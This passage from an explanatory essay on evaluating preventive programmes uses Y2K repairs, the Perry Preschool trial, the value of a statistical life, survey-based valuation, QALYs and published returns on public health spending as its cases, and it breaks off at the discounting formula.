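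Quiggin asks why Australia did not copy Italy, if countries could rely on American work. This is a good point about Australia alone, but not every country could have copied Italy, because then nobody would have built the tools or pressed the suppliers. Italy's quiet New Year is evidence about what happens when one country does less while others do a lot, but it is weak evidence about what would have happened if nobody had made repairs. A trial of sirens has the same problem if the control district can hear its neighbour's sirens.

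Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see what happened, which gave them evidence that most preventive programmes lack. Thomas describes a Swedish nuclear plant whose reactor shut down in such a test. At the food company Kraft, engineers tested 832 industrial controllers, found that 83 used dates, and found faults in 4% of those, or about three machines. Results like these support both sides, because a few faults were serious enough to justify looking for them, but most of the equipment would have been fine. A test cannot show how much harm a fault would have done, since staff might have restarted the machine within minutes.

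The remaining disagreement is partly about which evidence should count. The senators based their defence of the spending on what experts believed in 1998 and early 1999, when forecasters expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%. Quiggin judges the programme by its results, and also argues that the case against it was decisive by mid-1999. One can accept that the early repairs were a sensible precaution and still think managers should have cut back as the forecasts improved.

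Quiggin points out that a manager who skipped Y2K repairs risked blame and lawsuits if anything broke, while one who overspent could credit the spending for the lack of trouble. Few officials wanted to check afterwards whether the money had been well spent. Australia's programme cost an estimated A$12bn, but the official account of it was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. In *Y2K*, Quiggin finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind after 25 years. Repairs to critical systems very probably prevented real damage, and checking microwave ovens probably did not, but nobody collected data on how much was spent on each.

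### A preschool trial with a forty-year follow-up

Social programmes sometimes have a control group, which the Year 2000 repairs lacked. The Perry Preschool Project began in Ypsilanti, Michigan, in 1962. Its researchers recruited 123 Black children who came from poor families and had low scores on IQ tests. They placed 58 in a preschool programme and 65 in a control group. The children in the programme attended classes on weekday mornings, most for two years, and a teacher visited each of their families every week.

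By the time both groups were 40, police had arrested 36% of the preschool group at least five times, compared with 55% of the control group. More of the preschool group had also finished high school. The effect was unusually large and lasting for a programme that ended when the children were about five.

The result also depends on few people. Roughly 21 people in the preschool group had at least five arrests, compared with 36 in the other group. The gap of 19 percentage points has a standard error of about 9, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 35 points. If two more people in the preschool group had reached five arrests, the result would have failed the usual statistical test. The team also compared the groups on many outcomes, and some of those would differ by chance.

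The assignment was not perfectly random. Staff moved a few children of working mothers out of the programme and into the control group, and they kept younger siblings in the same group as older ones. Economists who reanalysed the data and corrected for these problems still found benefits, but they disagree about how much the boys gained. Critics also point out that most of the control children stayed at home, whereas many poor children today would attend some other preschool. A new programme would have to improve on that alternative, so even a perfect copy of Perry might achieve less.

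### Near misses and surrogate outcomes

Few funders can wait forty years, so evaluators often count something that happens sooner or more often. Near misses are attractive because they are more common than deaths. Suppose rescuers in the flood region pulled 900 people a year from flooded cellars before the sirens were installed and 600 a year afterwards. The fall of 300 has a standard deviation of about 39, so one year of data from before and one from after would be enough to detect it. The evaluator could then infer that deaths had also fallen by a third.

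That inference assumes that the ratio of rescues to deaths stays constant. If the sirens lead trapped people to call for help earlier, rescues might rise while deaths fall. Counts also depend on reporting. A fire brigade that starts recording every call will seem to have more near misses, and one that fears criticism may record fewer. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes the Senate committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, as saying that many people overseas were too embarrassed to discuss their computer problems.

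Even an accurate count of zero failures leaves uncertainty about how many to expect later. Quiggin used the computer faults of 1999 to predict those of 2000. One consultancy had estimated that 35% of all failures would occur in 1999, so he expected about twice as many the next year. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. He was close to right, but the data left room for a higher number. If the expected number for 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and the forecast for 2000 would have been about six.

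Near misses are more reliable for finding causes than for estimating rates. Thomas cites an aluminium plant whose control system could not handle the 366th day of 1996 and shut down, damaging equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about the shutdown in time to override the same software by hand, and they did not need to know how common the fault was to do so.

A surrogate outcome is an intermediate result that researchers measure in place of the one they care about, such as cholesterol in place of heart deaths. It is the first link in the chained models described earlier, and it misleads when the programme also affects the final outcome by another route. In a World Health Organization trial, the drug clofibrate lowered cholesterol, so it would have looked successful by that measure alone, but it seems to have killed more people than it saved. Its fatal complications affected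 only about 1 patient in 1,000 each year.

A surrogate can also make a programme look worse than it is, as the Perry trial shows. The preschool children's IQ scores rose at first, but within a few years they were close to those of the control group. An evaluator who relied on IQ at age ten would have concluded that the benefits had disappeared and missed the difference in arrests thirty years later.

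## Putting a money value on small reductions in risk

After estimating how much a programme reduces the risk of death, analysts can value that reduction by what people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk.

### From a small payment to a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is a person's willingness to pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If each resident of the flood region would pay £20 a year, instead of the £12 assumed earlier, for the cut of 1 in 100,000, the value is £20 ÷ 0.00001, or £2m.

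The £2m figure is a rate, so it doesn't imply that anyone in the region has £2m or would accept death in return for it. Similarly, a driver can reach 60 miles an hour on a two-mile trip. UK officials call the figure the "value of a prevented fatality", and HM Treasury stresses that it is the value of a small change in risk, not the value of a life. The Treasury adds that the figure is not for use in emergencies or rescues. A man trapped in a flooded cellar, for example, faces a risk of death far higher than 1 in 100,000.

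A little algebra shows what the rate depends on. Suppose a resident has a probability p of dying this year. Her outlook is worth u to her if she lives and v if she dies, where v may reflect the money she would leave to her children. Her expected wellbeing is (1 − p)u + pv. Cutting p by a small amount d raises it by d(u − v). Paying £m lowers it by about mk, where k is the wellbeing she expects from one more pound. The most she would pay makes the loss equal to the gain, so mk = d(u − v), and

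value of a statistical life = m ÷ d = (u − v) ÷ k.

The value is therefore higher for someone with more to live for. It is also higher for rich people, because an extra pound matters less to them, and critics object to this. The approximation works only when the payment is small compared with the person's income, so very large risks need separate treatment.

The million residents each value the flood programme at £20 a year, or £20m in total. It costs £10m, so the benefit-cost ratio is 2. Also counting the £4m of avoided rescue and hospital spending would raise the ratio to 2.4.

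### Adding up a million small benefits

A loaf of bread feeds whoever buys it, so it is worth baking only if that buyer values it at more than it costs. A siren protects everyone who can hear it, and its value is the sum of what it is worth to all of them. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that a society has the efficient amount of a shared good when

the sum of everyone's willingness to pay for one more unit = the cost of that unit.

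Suppose the region could add a second siren network for another £10m a year, which would lower the risk from 2 in 100,000 to 1.6 in 100,000. Each resident would value the further cut at £8. The total is £8m, less than the cost, so the region should stop at one network.

Under this test, it makes no difference how many people share a given total benefit. A gain of £20 to each of a million residents counts for as much as a gain of £1m to each of twenty landowners. A 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk should count even if nobody would notice it. An official who ignored every benefit below £25 a person would reject ten programmes like this one if she assessed them separately, even though together they would be worth £200 per resident and cost £100 per resident.

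The total would still be £20m if half the residents valued the sirens at £40 and the other half lived on a hill and valued them at nothing. But a tax of £10 on each resident would leave the people on the hill worse off.

A benefit is harder to measure when it is spread thinly over many people. In a population of a million, an analyst who overestimates each resident's willingness to pay by £5 overstates the total by £5m. Most people have never thought about what they would pay to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000.

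### Wages, purchases and surveys

The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* points out that people already take safety into account when they choose jobs and buy products. Economists use both kinds of choice to estimate the value of small reductions in risk. Suppose two roofing jobs are identical except that each year one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death and pays £200 more. A roofer who is just willing to take the riskier job values a statistical life at £200 ÷ 0.0001, or £2m.

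Dangerous work is often also dirty or far from home, and some of the extra pay may compensate for that. Workers may misjudge the risk, and those who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than other people.

Purchases have a different weakness, which is that they give only a minimum value. If a smoke alarm costs £3 a year and cuts its owner's annual risk of death by 1 in 500,000, buying it implies a value of at least £1.5m per death prevented, but the owner might have been willing to pay ten times as much for the alarm. Researchers need to know how many people stop buying as the price rises, and whether buyers understand how much safer the alarm makes them.

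HM Treasury calls these methods "revealed preference" and trusts them more than "stated preference", which means asking people what they would pay. It warns that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent, and tells officials to use them only where good evidence from behaviour is lacking. Many preventive programmes lack such evidence because they provide things individuals can't buy, such as a siren network. The UK government's value for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) comes from surveys.

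### Official values in the United States and Britain

US transport policy currently values a statistical life at $14.2m for analyses with a base year of 2025, a figure that took effect on 20 March 2026, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The figure for 2012 was $9.1m. The 56% rise comes from adjusting for prices and real incomes under the method officials adopted in 2013, not from new research showing that Americans place more value on reducing their risk of death.

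British values are much lower. In 2002 a transport minister told Parliament that his department used £1.14m, in 2000 prices, for both roads and railways (Hansard, 2002). The London Economic reported a figure of about £1.8m in October 2019, and the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* gives the current one. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes how the department updates the figure every year. But the method of estimating willingness to pay dates from 1997, according to TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*.

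The London Economic reported on an academic study that called the British measure invalid and proposed £8.59m. The American figure for 2019, $10.9m, was worth about £8.5m at that year's exchange rate. Americans are richer than the British, but not nearly five times richer, so much of the gap must come from different methods or different attitudes to risk.

| Value of a statistical life | Worth of the sirens to each resident | Total | Benefit-cost ratio |
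|---|---|---|---|
| £1.14m (UK, 2000 prices) | £11.40 | £11.4m | 1.1 |
| £1.8m (UK, as reported in 2019) | £18.00 | £18.0m | 1.8 |
| £8.59m (proposal reported in 2019) | £85.90 | £85.9m | 8.6 |

The flood programme passes at all three values because each is above its break-even value of £1m. If it cost £30m a year, it would fail at both official values but pass easily at the proposed one.

Governments also have to decide whether to value everyone's safety equally. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance in 2024 that doubled the value for children. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) and went back to one value for all ages. The economist Kip Viscusi had told the commission that its approach had "no sound rationale". If children were a fifth of the flood region's population, doubling the value of their safety would raise the programme's benefits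 from £20m to £24m.

### Survey answers that barely change with the size of the benefit

The best-known evidence against surveys came from Exxon's preparations for a lawsuit it expected over an oil spill. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected officials to claim damages on behalf of people who would never visit the area but still cared about it, and to measure their loss with surveys, a method called contingent valuation. It hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to study how accurate such surveys were.

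Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked people what they would pay to keep migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil, a problem the researchers had read about in a newspaper. One group was asked about a programme that would save 2,000 birds, another about saving 20,000, and a third about saving 200,000. The three groups gave essentially the same answers, despite the hundredfold range in the number of birds saved. William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass this "simple test" of whether people would pay more to save more birds. A companion survey about preventing either small oil spills or all oil spills produced similar results.

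Economists use the term scope insensitivity when the amount people say they would pay for a reduction in risk changes too little with the size of the reduction. This matters a great deal for the value of a statistical life, because analysts calculate it by dividing that amount by the size of the reduction. If people say £20 whatever reduction they are offered, halving the reduction doubles the estimated value of a statistical life.

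| Cut in annual risk of death | Stated willingness to pay | Implied value of a statistical life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £20 | £20m |
| 1 in 100,000 | £20 | £2m |
| 1 in 10,000 | £20 | £200,000 |

An analyst could then get almost any value by choosing which risk to ask about.

Exxon stood to gain if surveys looked unreliable. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, wrote in 2010 that the team had chosen its lines of research without pressure or guidance from the company. In his preface to the same edition, Desvousges describes a list of research ideas that Exxon had sent out and thanks its staff for "invaluable guidance". The funding is a reason to look closely at the design, but it was simple and other researchers could repeat it.

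One defence is that the respondents may have cared about whether the species survives, in which case they could reasonably give the same answer for 2,000 birds and 20,000 if neither loss threatens it. This defence is much weaker for a person's own risk of death. Someone who would pay £20 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000 should pay close to £200 to avoid one ten times as large, unless they can't easily afford £200.

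### The NOAA panel and later defences of surveys

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel of experts, including the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether such surveys were reliable enough to use. In 1993 the panel said that surveys should pass a scope test, in which researchers check whether separate groups give different answers when asked about harms of different sizes. It also recommended asking people how they would vote on a programme at a stated cost to them, instead of asking them to name a price. Researchers vary the cost between respondents and estimate average willingness to pay from the share who vote yes at each cost.

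A survey can pass the scope test and still be of little use for valuing risk. If people would pay £20 for a cut in risk of 1 in 100,000 and £22 for a cut of 1 in 10,000, a large enough sample would show that the answers differ, but the implied value of a statistical life would fall from £2m to £220,000. Voting questions have a separate problem, which researchers call "fat tails", where some people keep voting yes however high the cost. If one person in ten still votes yes at £1,000, those people alone add at least £100 to the average willingness to pay.

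Boyle's foreword to the 2010 edition of Desvousges and colleagues partly defends surveys. He argues that a scope test with separate groups is harder for respondents than shopping is for customers, who can see a small jar and a large one side by side. Researchers have therefore moved towards choice experiments, in which each person compares several options. One comparison found these more sensitive to scope than a conventional survey, but Boyle also cites evidence that they may overstate willingness to pay by more.

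He reports a review of 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones. In the median study, hypothetical answers overstated willingness to pay by 35%. Correcting for that would reduce the flood region's £20 to about £15, and the programme would still pass. Reusing a survey's results elsewhere adds further error. *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species* (2008) used a statistical model to predict the results of surveys on rare species, and the predictions were wrong by 34–45% on average.

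Errors of this size are tolerable for a programme with a ratio of 2. Scope insensitivity can produce tenfold or larger errors, so a survey that covers only one size of risk reduction deserves much less trust.

### Paying for safety and accepting money to give it up

Economists can ask what residents would pay to gain the sirens or what they would accept to lose them. For a change worth about £20, standard theory predicts nearly the same answer to both questions, since £20 hardly changes anyone's wealth. But people usually ask for considerably more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to a random half of their participants. The owners typically wanted about twice as much to sell a mug as the others would pay to buy one.

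Suppose each resident would pay £8 for the sirens but would want £16 to give them up, and the sirens cost £10 per resident. A region without sirens should not install them, but a region that has them should keep them, even though they protect people equally well in both places.

*Contingent Valuation* explains that the correct measure depends on who is entitled to the good. If the residents are entitled to the protection they have, the measure is the amount they would accept to lose it. The same applies when a developer wants to build something that would worsen the flooding. The NOAA panel preferred questions about willingness to pay because they give the more cautious figure. This keeps damage claims down, but it can undervalue prevention when the alternative is to let somebody impose a new risk on people without their consent.

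Part of the gap may reflect a real preference, since losing protection may feel worse than never having had it. A person's income also limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. Another part may come from confusion about an unfamiliar question. If the decision changes with the wording, an analyst should report both results.

### Valuing years of life

Two programmes that prevent the same number of deaths may save very different numbers of years of life. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) capture this difference. The Treasury values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, as the minister Lord Livermore confirmed in a March 2025 answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025).

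If the people saved by the sirens each have 30 healthy years left, averting ten deaths gains 300 QALYs, worth £21m. If they are elderly and each have ten healthy years left, the gain is worth only £7m, and health gains alone no longer cover the programme's £10m cost. An analyst who uses the value of a statistical life would report £20m in both cases.

The result also depends on the price put on each QALY. In 2009 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to fund, treated £30,000 per QALY as its upper limit. At that price, even 300 QALYs are worth only £9m.

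British departments have sometimes used different values. *A Scoping Study on the Valuation of Risks to Life and Health* lists £60,000 for a year of life, but also £27,000 (2004 prices) from the environment department. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* proposes using gains in life expectancy as a common unit, from which analysts could derive consistent values for a statistical life, a life-year and a QALY. Officials would still have to decide whether saving an elderly person should count for less than saving a younger one.

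### Gains in schooling, work and peace of mind

QALYs cover only health, while prevention often has other benefits. *The Potential to Forgo Social Welfare Gains* (Cohen and Patel, 2009) cites a review of 1,697 economic evaluations in public health. Of these, 73% measured the cost of producing health, for example the cost per QALY, and only 2.5% were cost-benefit analyses.

Cohen and Patel then looked at ten studies that counted gains beyond health, which in two cases made up most of the benefit. In a model of a Canadian programme that would prescribe heroin to people who injected drugs, less crime accounted for 63% of the savings. When American paediatricians advised parents on preventing injuries, the advice saved the health service $230m a year and preserved $660m a year of the children's future work.

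These omissions do not always change the decision. In a study of compulsory bicycle helmets in Israel, the policy cost $20.1m and saved the health service $44.2m, so it was worthwhile even without counting other benefits. Cohen and Patel also chose their ten studies to illustrate the problem, so the sample cannot show how often such omissions lead to a bad decision. The risk of a bad decision is greatest for programmes like the Perry preschool, whose lasting effects included fewer arrests and more children finishing high school.

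Cost-benefit analysts can price such effects separately. For example, the Home Office publishes estimates of what different crimes cost society. But analysts then have to avoid counting the same benefit twice. If residents say they would pay £20 for the sirens partly because they would sleep better, adding a separate value for better sleep would overstate the total.

Another approach is to measure people's satisfaction with their lives. A wellbeing year, or WELLBY, is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Researchers look for statistical links between life satisfaction and circumstances such as having a job, rather than asking people how much a programme improved their lives. HM Treasury notes that unemployed people are less happy than people in work, even after accounting for their lower income. An analyst who counted only lost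 wages would miss this difference. The method depends on separating cause from correlation, since unhappy people may also find it harder to get work.

WELLBYs could in principle capture reduced fear. Suppose the sirens raise the life satisfaction of each of the region's one million residents by a thousandth of a point. That would be 1,000 WELLBYs a year, worth £13m at an illustrative £13,000 each, which is more than the whole programme costs. But if survey answers have a standard deviation of two points, a study would need about 63 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

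For defence, the Treasury accepts that officials often cannot put a money value on the benefit, so they typically use cost-effectiveness analysis instead.

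## What measured returns to prevention show

In *Is Prevention Better than Cure?* (1986), the economist Louise Russell looked at vaccination against smallpox and measles, drugs for high blood pressure, and exercise. She found that many preventive measures improve health but rarely reduce medical spending, contrary to advocates' frequent promise that prevention will pay for itself. *Preventing chronic disease* (2009) reports that hundreds of later studies found the same. Blood pressure drugs, cancer screening, and diet and exercise to prevent diabetes all add more to medical costs than they save.

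### Why most preventive care adds to spending

The Congressional Budget Office (2009), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, explained the reason in a letter to a congressman. Doctors do not know who will fall ill, so they usually have to treat many people to avert one case, and most of those people would have stayed well anyway.

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people at £50 each. Ten of them would otherwise develop an illness that costs £3,000 to treat, and the test lets doctors prevent five of these cases. The clinic spends £50,000 to save £15,000. But if each of the five people gains two QALYs, the net cost of £35,000 buys ten QALYs at £3,500 each, which is very good value by the standards of most health services.

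In general, let c be the cost per person, r the cut in each person's chance of illness, S the cost of treating a case, Q the QALYs gained when a case is averted, and v the value of a QALY. Then prevention

saves money if r × S > c, and

is worth its cost if r × (S + vQ) > c.

In the example, r is 0.005 and the cost is £50. The left side is £15 in the first test and £215 in the second, which values a QALY at £20,000. The "saves money" test is stricter because it gives health itself a value of zero.

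Screening also leads to follow-up tests for people who don't have the disease, and these tests cost money and can cause complications. *An Ounce of Prevention* (Newhouse, 2020) cites a large American study of mammography in which 116 of every 1,000 women screened had a result that called for further investigation. Of those 116, 111 did not have breast cancer.

Even over decades, the savings from prevention do not always cover its cost. CBO cites a 30-year projection of wider use of recommended measures against heart disease, such as monitoring blood pressure in diabetics. Heart attacks and strokes would fall substantially, but the savings would cover only about 10% of the cost. People who survive also later need care for other illnesses.

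### Treatment rarely faces the same test

During the 2008 US presidential campaign, several candidates proposed to control health spending through prevention. Cohen, Neumann and Weinstein (2008), in *Does Preventive Care Save Money?*, checked the claim against a registry of cost-effectiveness studies. According to the extracts in Angry Bear's *Measuring costs in health care*, the 599 articles they used, published between 2000 and 2005, contained 1,500 estimates of cost per QALY, 279 for prevention and 1,221 for treatment.

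Slightly fewer than 20% of the preventive measures saved money. About 60% cost more than they saved, but many people in health care would consider the price reasonable. The remaining fifth were expensive for what they achieved, and a few made people's health worse. Treatments had almost the same results, with about 20% saving money and about 60% reasonably priced.

The measured returns to prevention therefore look like those of ordinary medicine, which supports the complaint that prevention is held to a double standard. Newhouse compares prevention to insurance, which has a definite cost now and may pay off later.

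Advocates of prevention are partly responsible for the stricter test it faces. In the late 1970s, Warner observed in *The Economic Implications of Preventive Health Care* that many of them promoted prevention by saying that it saved health care dollars. It is fair to ask whether the savings will appear if a minister plans to spend them on something else, but someone who only wants healthier people has no reason to require them. Nobody has to promise savings to justify cancer treatment, because patients need it whether or not it saves money, and their doctors and families can see what it does for them.

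An average across all preventive measures is of little use for choosing between them. Newhouse's examples range from $160 per QALY for screening newborns for a rare metabolic disorder to $10m per QALY for giving antibiotics to children with moderate heart defects before inserting a urinary catheter. The value of a single measure can also depend on who receives it. Cholesterol drugs, for example, are much better value for people at high risk of heart disease than for everyone else.

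Even the preventive measures that save money save little compared with total health spending. *Greater use of preventive services in U.S. health care could save lives* estimates that raising the use of twenty proven services to 90% of the people who should receive them would have saved $3.7bn in 2006, or 0.2% of US health spending. A much better reason to raise their use is that it would also have averted the loss of more than two million years of life every year.

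### Cheaper ways to reach a whole population

Most of this evidence comes from clinics, where staff treat patients individually. A law or a change to the water supply can protect millions of people without individual treatment. Chokshi and Farley (2012), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Environmental Approaches to Disease Prevention*, used a later version of the same registry to compare the two approaches. They called a measure "environmental" if it changed people's surroundings, as a ban on trans fats does.

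| Type of prevention | Studies | Cost estimates | Share that saved money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 401 | 1,259 | 16% |
| Aimed at individuals outside clinics | 37 | 83 | 13% |
| Environmental | 31 | 59 | 46% |

The result fits Rose's argument for population strategies, since a tiny benefit to each person can be worthwhile if reaching them costs almost nothing. One of the studies estimated that a tax that cut Americans' sodium intake by 6% would save $22.4bn and add 1.3 million QALYs over the lifetimes of people then aged 40 to 85.

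The figure of 46% comes from only 31 studies, and Chokshi and Farley warn that researchers may not have reported environmental measures that failed. They also note that an environmental measure can be poor value, such as a building regulation that prevents extremely rare injuries. Still, only 59 of the 1,401 estimates (4%) were for environmental measures, so the claim that a fifth or less of prevention saves money is mainly about prevention in clinics.

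### The return of 14.3 to 1

The most widely quoted evidence on the other side is *Return on investment of public health interventions*. Masters and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that reported a return on investment or a benefit-cost ratio for public health programmes in rich countries. They give a median return of 14.3 from 34 estimates and a median benefit-cost ratio of 8.3 from 23. National programmes appear to do far better than local ones, with a median return of 27.2 compared with 4.1. They conclude that cuts to public health budgets are a false economy.

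These medians do not match the review's own tables, which list every estimate. A few extreme results barely affect a median, which is the middle value, whereas one huge result can dominate a mean. The table below counts both ends of a range as separate estimates.

| | Values listed | Reported median | Calculated mean | Calculated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns, local | 24 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
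| Returns, national | 19 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 2.2 |
| Returns, all | 43 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 2.2 |
| Benefit-cost ratios, local | 11 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Benefit-cost ratios, national | 17 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 6.1 |
| Benefit-cost ratios, all | 28 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 6.4 |

Each of the three reported median returns equals the corresponding mean to one decimal place, so 14.3 is almost certainly a mean mislabelled as a median. The true median is about 2.2, or 2.8 if each range counts once at its midpoint. The gap between local and national programmes also disappears when true medians are used, because it came from a handful of national estimates. These include returns of 17 to 221 for controlling lead paint, −21 to 174 for vaccinating healthy workers against flu, and 55 for a tax on sugary drinks. Masters and colleagues say that the most extreme returns tended to come from weaker studies, and they rated the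 lead paint study as poor.

A typical return of 2.2 would still be good, but it would be lower than the estimated return on treatment. The reviewers compared their 14.3 with a return of 3.16 for extra NHS spending, which they derived from a cost of £13,000 per QALY and a value of £60,000. Those figures actually give (60,000 − 13,000) ÷ 13,000, or 3.6. However, the NHS figure includes a monetary value for every year of health gained, while many of the prevention studies counted only savings in medical costs, so the comparison does not show that treatment is the better investment.

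The reviewers also multiplied a £200m cut in English public health funding by eight and concluded that it would cost about £1.6bn. With the recalculated median of 6.4, the figure would be about £1.3bn. Both estimates rest on the assumption that councils would cut programmes as good as those that researchers chose to study, but a sensible council would try to cut its worst programmes first.

### What makes published returns look high

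Masters and colleagues think publication bias is likely. Suppose 100 towns each evaluate a programme whose true benefit-cost ratio is exactly 1, and their estimates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1. If journals publish only ratios above 2, about 16 of the evaluations would be published, with an average ratio of 2.5. Readers would then believe that a break-even programme returns two and a half times its cost, even if every published study were honest and competent.

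Failed programmes missing from the literature are hard to count, but their absence is sometimes noticeable. *Modelling in economic evaluation of mental health prevention* covers 61 programmes, of which 34% saved money and none was both worse and more expensive than the alternative. Publication bias could produce this result. Researchers may also have modelled only programmes that had already worked in trials, in which case the results would be accurate for those programmes but misleading about prevention in general.

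A trial may follow people for two years, after which a model has to assume how long the effect lasts. If a £500 exercise course saves £100 a year, its benefit-cost ratio, ignoring discounting, is 4 if the effect lasts twenty years and 0.6 if it lasts three. *Direct, Indirect, and Intangible Costs in the Management of Dental Caries*, a review of tooth decay in children, reports that long-term models consistently favour prevention, while some trials find only small gains in QALYs. The reviewers think the trials were probably too short. That is plausible because tooth decay takes years to develop, but a model that simply assumes the benefit continues cannot confirm it.

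Some of the measured gains from prevention don't go to any budget. Masters and colleagues write that each £1 invested will return £14 to "the wider health and social care economy", but their tables include preschool classes and therapy for young offenders, where much of the gain is higher earnings and less crime. Turner and colleagues recommend that analysts break returns down by who receives them, and advise against phrases such as "every dollar invested generates" when the total includes more than cash.

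Definitions of return vary even within one field. Sports bodies often use the "social return on investment", a broad ratio that includes benefits such as confidence and friendship. *Do investments in sport pay off* (Koch, Kendelényi-Gulyás and colleagues, 2026) collected 17 such ratios for sport and exercise programmes. They ranged from 0.03 to 101.05, with a median of 5.07 and a mean of 12.22. Weighting the studies by their number of participants gave a mean of 7.07, which fell to 2.72 without the highest estimate. Almost none of the studies reported a margin of error, so nobody can tell how much of the variation is due to chance.

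Other errors understate the value of prevention. A study that stops after one year misses any later benefit, and US budget rules can leave out savings even when officials expect them. If Congress funds a prevention programme through its annual spending bills, supporters cannot count later savings in Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people, against its cost. CBO explains that the rules exist partly to stop politicians from using uncertain future savings to justify definite spending now.

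Four U.S. senators introduced the *Preventive Health Savings Act* in November 2025. It would let committee leaders ask CBO to estimate savings from prevention for the two decades after the usual ten-year window. The American Medical Association supports the idea, and its *Extend the federal budget window to boost preventive health* argues that ten years is often too short for the savings to appear. Congress could use the estimates for information only, not to meet its budget limits. This seems a reasonable compromise, although it would not help the majority of preventive measures, which improve health without ever saving money.

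### Buildings that withstand floods and storms

Engineers face a similar problem when they decide whether to strengthen a building against a disaster that may never reach it. The best-known American figures come from the National Institute of Building Sciences. Its *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) estimates that, for every $1 spent, federal grants for reducing disaster damage save $6 and modern building codes save $11 compared with the standards of around 1990. The institute's 2005 study put the return on federal grants at $4.

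These figures come from models of damage with and without the protection. Suppose raising a house above flood level costs £30,000, and a flood with a 1 in 50 chance each year would do £60,000 of damage. Raising the house avoids an expected loss of 60,000 ÷ 50, or £1,200 a year. Over 75 years that comes to £90,000, a benefit-cost ratio of 3 before discounting. If the true chance of a flood is 1 in 100, the ratio is 1.5.

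Analysts can estimate the chance of a flood from decades of river records and can inspect houses that flooded, so the institute's estimate of what would have happened without the grants has a firmer basis than such estimates for most social programmes. The savings include avoided deaths and injuries, which analysts value with the methods described earlier, and losses that owners and insurers would have borne. Most of the savings are therefore not cash for the government that pays for the grants.

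The average of $6 also comes from projects that officials selected. Applicants for federal grants generally have to show that their project's benefits exceed its costs, so the next $1bn might go to less exposed buildings and return less. If climate change is making floods more common, models based on past river records would understate the benefit.

### The marginal value of public funds

In 2020 the economists Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser published *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, which compares 133 American policies with a single measure. Their ratio separates gains to people from gains to the budget:

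marginal value of public funds = beneficiaries' willingness to pay ÷ net cost to the government.

The net cost is what the government spends, minus any later savings and extra tax revenue from the policy. In the flood region's original figures, residents valued the sirens at £12m, and the sirens cost £10m and saved £4m of public spending. The marginal value of public funds is 12 ÷ (10 − 4), or 2, so residents gain £2 for each £1 of net cost. If the savings reached £10m, the net cost would be zero and economists would call the ratio infinite.

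Hendren and Sprung-Keyser found the highest values for spending on the health and education of children from poor families. These policies averaged more than 5, and many paid for themselves, while policies for adults generally scored between 0.5 and 2. A programme that makes children healthier or better educated can raise the tax they pay over their whole working lives. This is the best evidence that some prevention saves the government money, though the saving may take a generation and comes through higher tax revenue as well as lower medical bills.

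The ratio becomes unstable when a policy nearly pays for itself. Suppose a £10,000 programme is worth £30,000 to a child's family and raises later tax payments by £4,000. The ratio is 30 ÷ 6, or 5. If the extra tax is £8,000, the ratio is 15, and at £10,000 it is infinite. Researchers often have to project earnings far beyond the years they have observed, so a modest forecasting error can produce any of these results. The difference between children's and adults' programmes as groups is more reliable than the ratio for any one programme.

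The method also needs a credible estimate of what a policy caused, and many of the estimates for children rely on following people into adulthood through surveys or tax records. Hahn, Hendren and colleagues (2024) have since applied the method to climate policy in *A Welfare Analysis of Policies Impacting Climate Change*. The benefits of climate policy are spread across the world and can't be traced to recipients through tax records, so the result depends heavily on the value analysts give to avoiding a tonne of carbon emissions.

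### Where the data are good and where they are missing

The measures work best when the harm is common, the cost per person is known and researchers can compare people who received the service with people who did not. Childhood vaccines, screening and help with quitting smoking meet these conditions, and early education sometimes does, although the Perry preschool trial was small. Flood protection for buildings is a partial exception, because engineers can use long records of past floods in place of a control group.

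Laws and taxes that protect everyone a little are harder to evaluate because they often leave no comparison group. They may be among the best investments in public health, but researchers have rarely studied them, so the evidence is much weaker than the headline returns suggest. A finance ministry that funds only programmes with a measured return will therefore tend to favour clinics over laws, even where a law would prevent more illness for the same money. There are too few past events to estimate an average return on military deterrence or preparation for a severe pandemic.

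## Discounting benefits that arrive late or in a crisis

The region pays for the flood sirens in the same year that they save lives, so an analyst can compare the cost and the benefit directly. A sea wall or a childhood health programme may cost money now and prevent harm decades later. Analysts use a discount rate to convert later benefits to their value today, and the choice of rate can decide whether the investment looks worthwhile.

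### The present-value formula

The value today of a benefit that arrives in t years is

present value = benefit ÷ (1 + r)^t,

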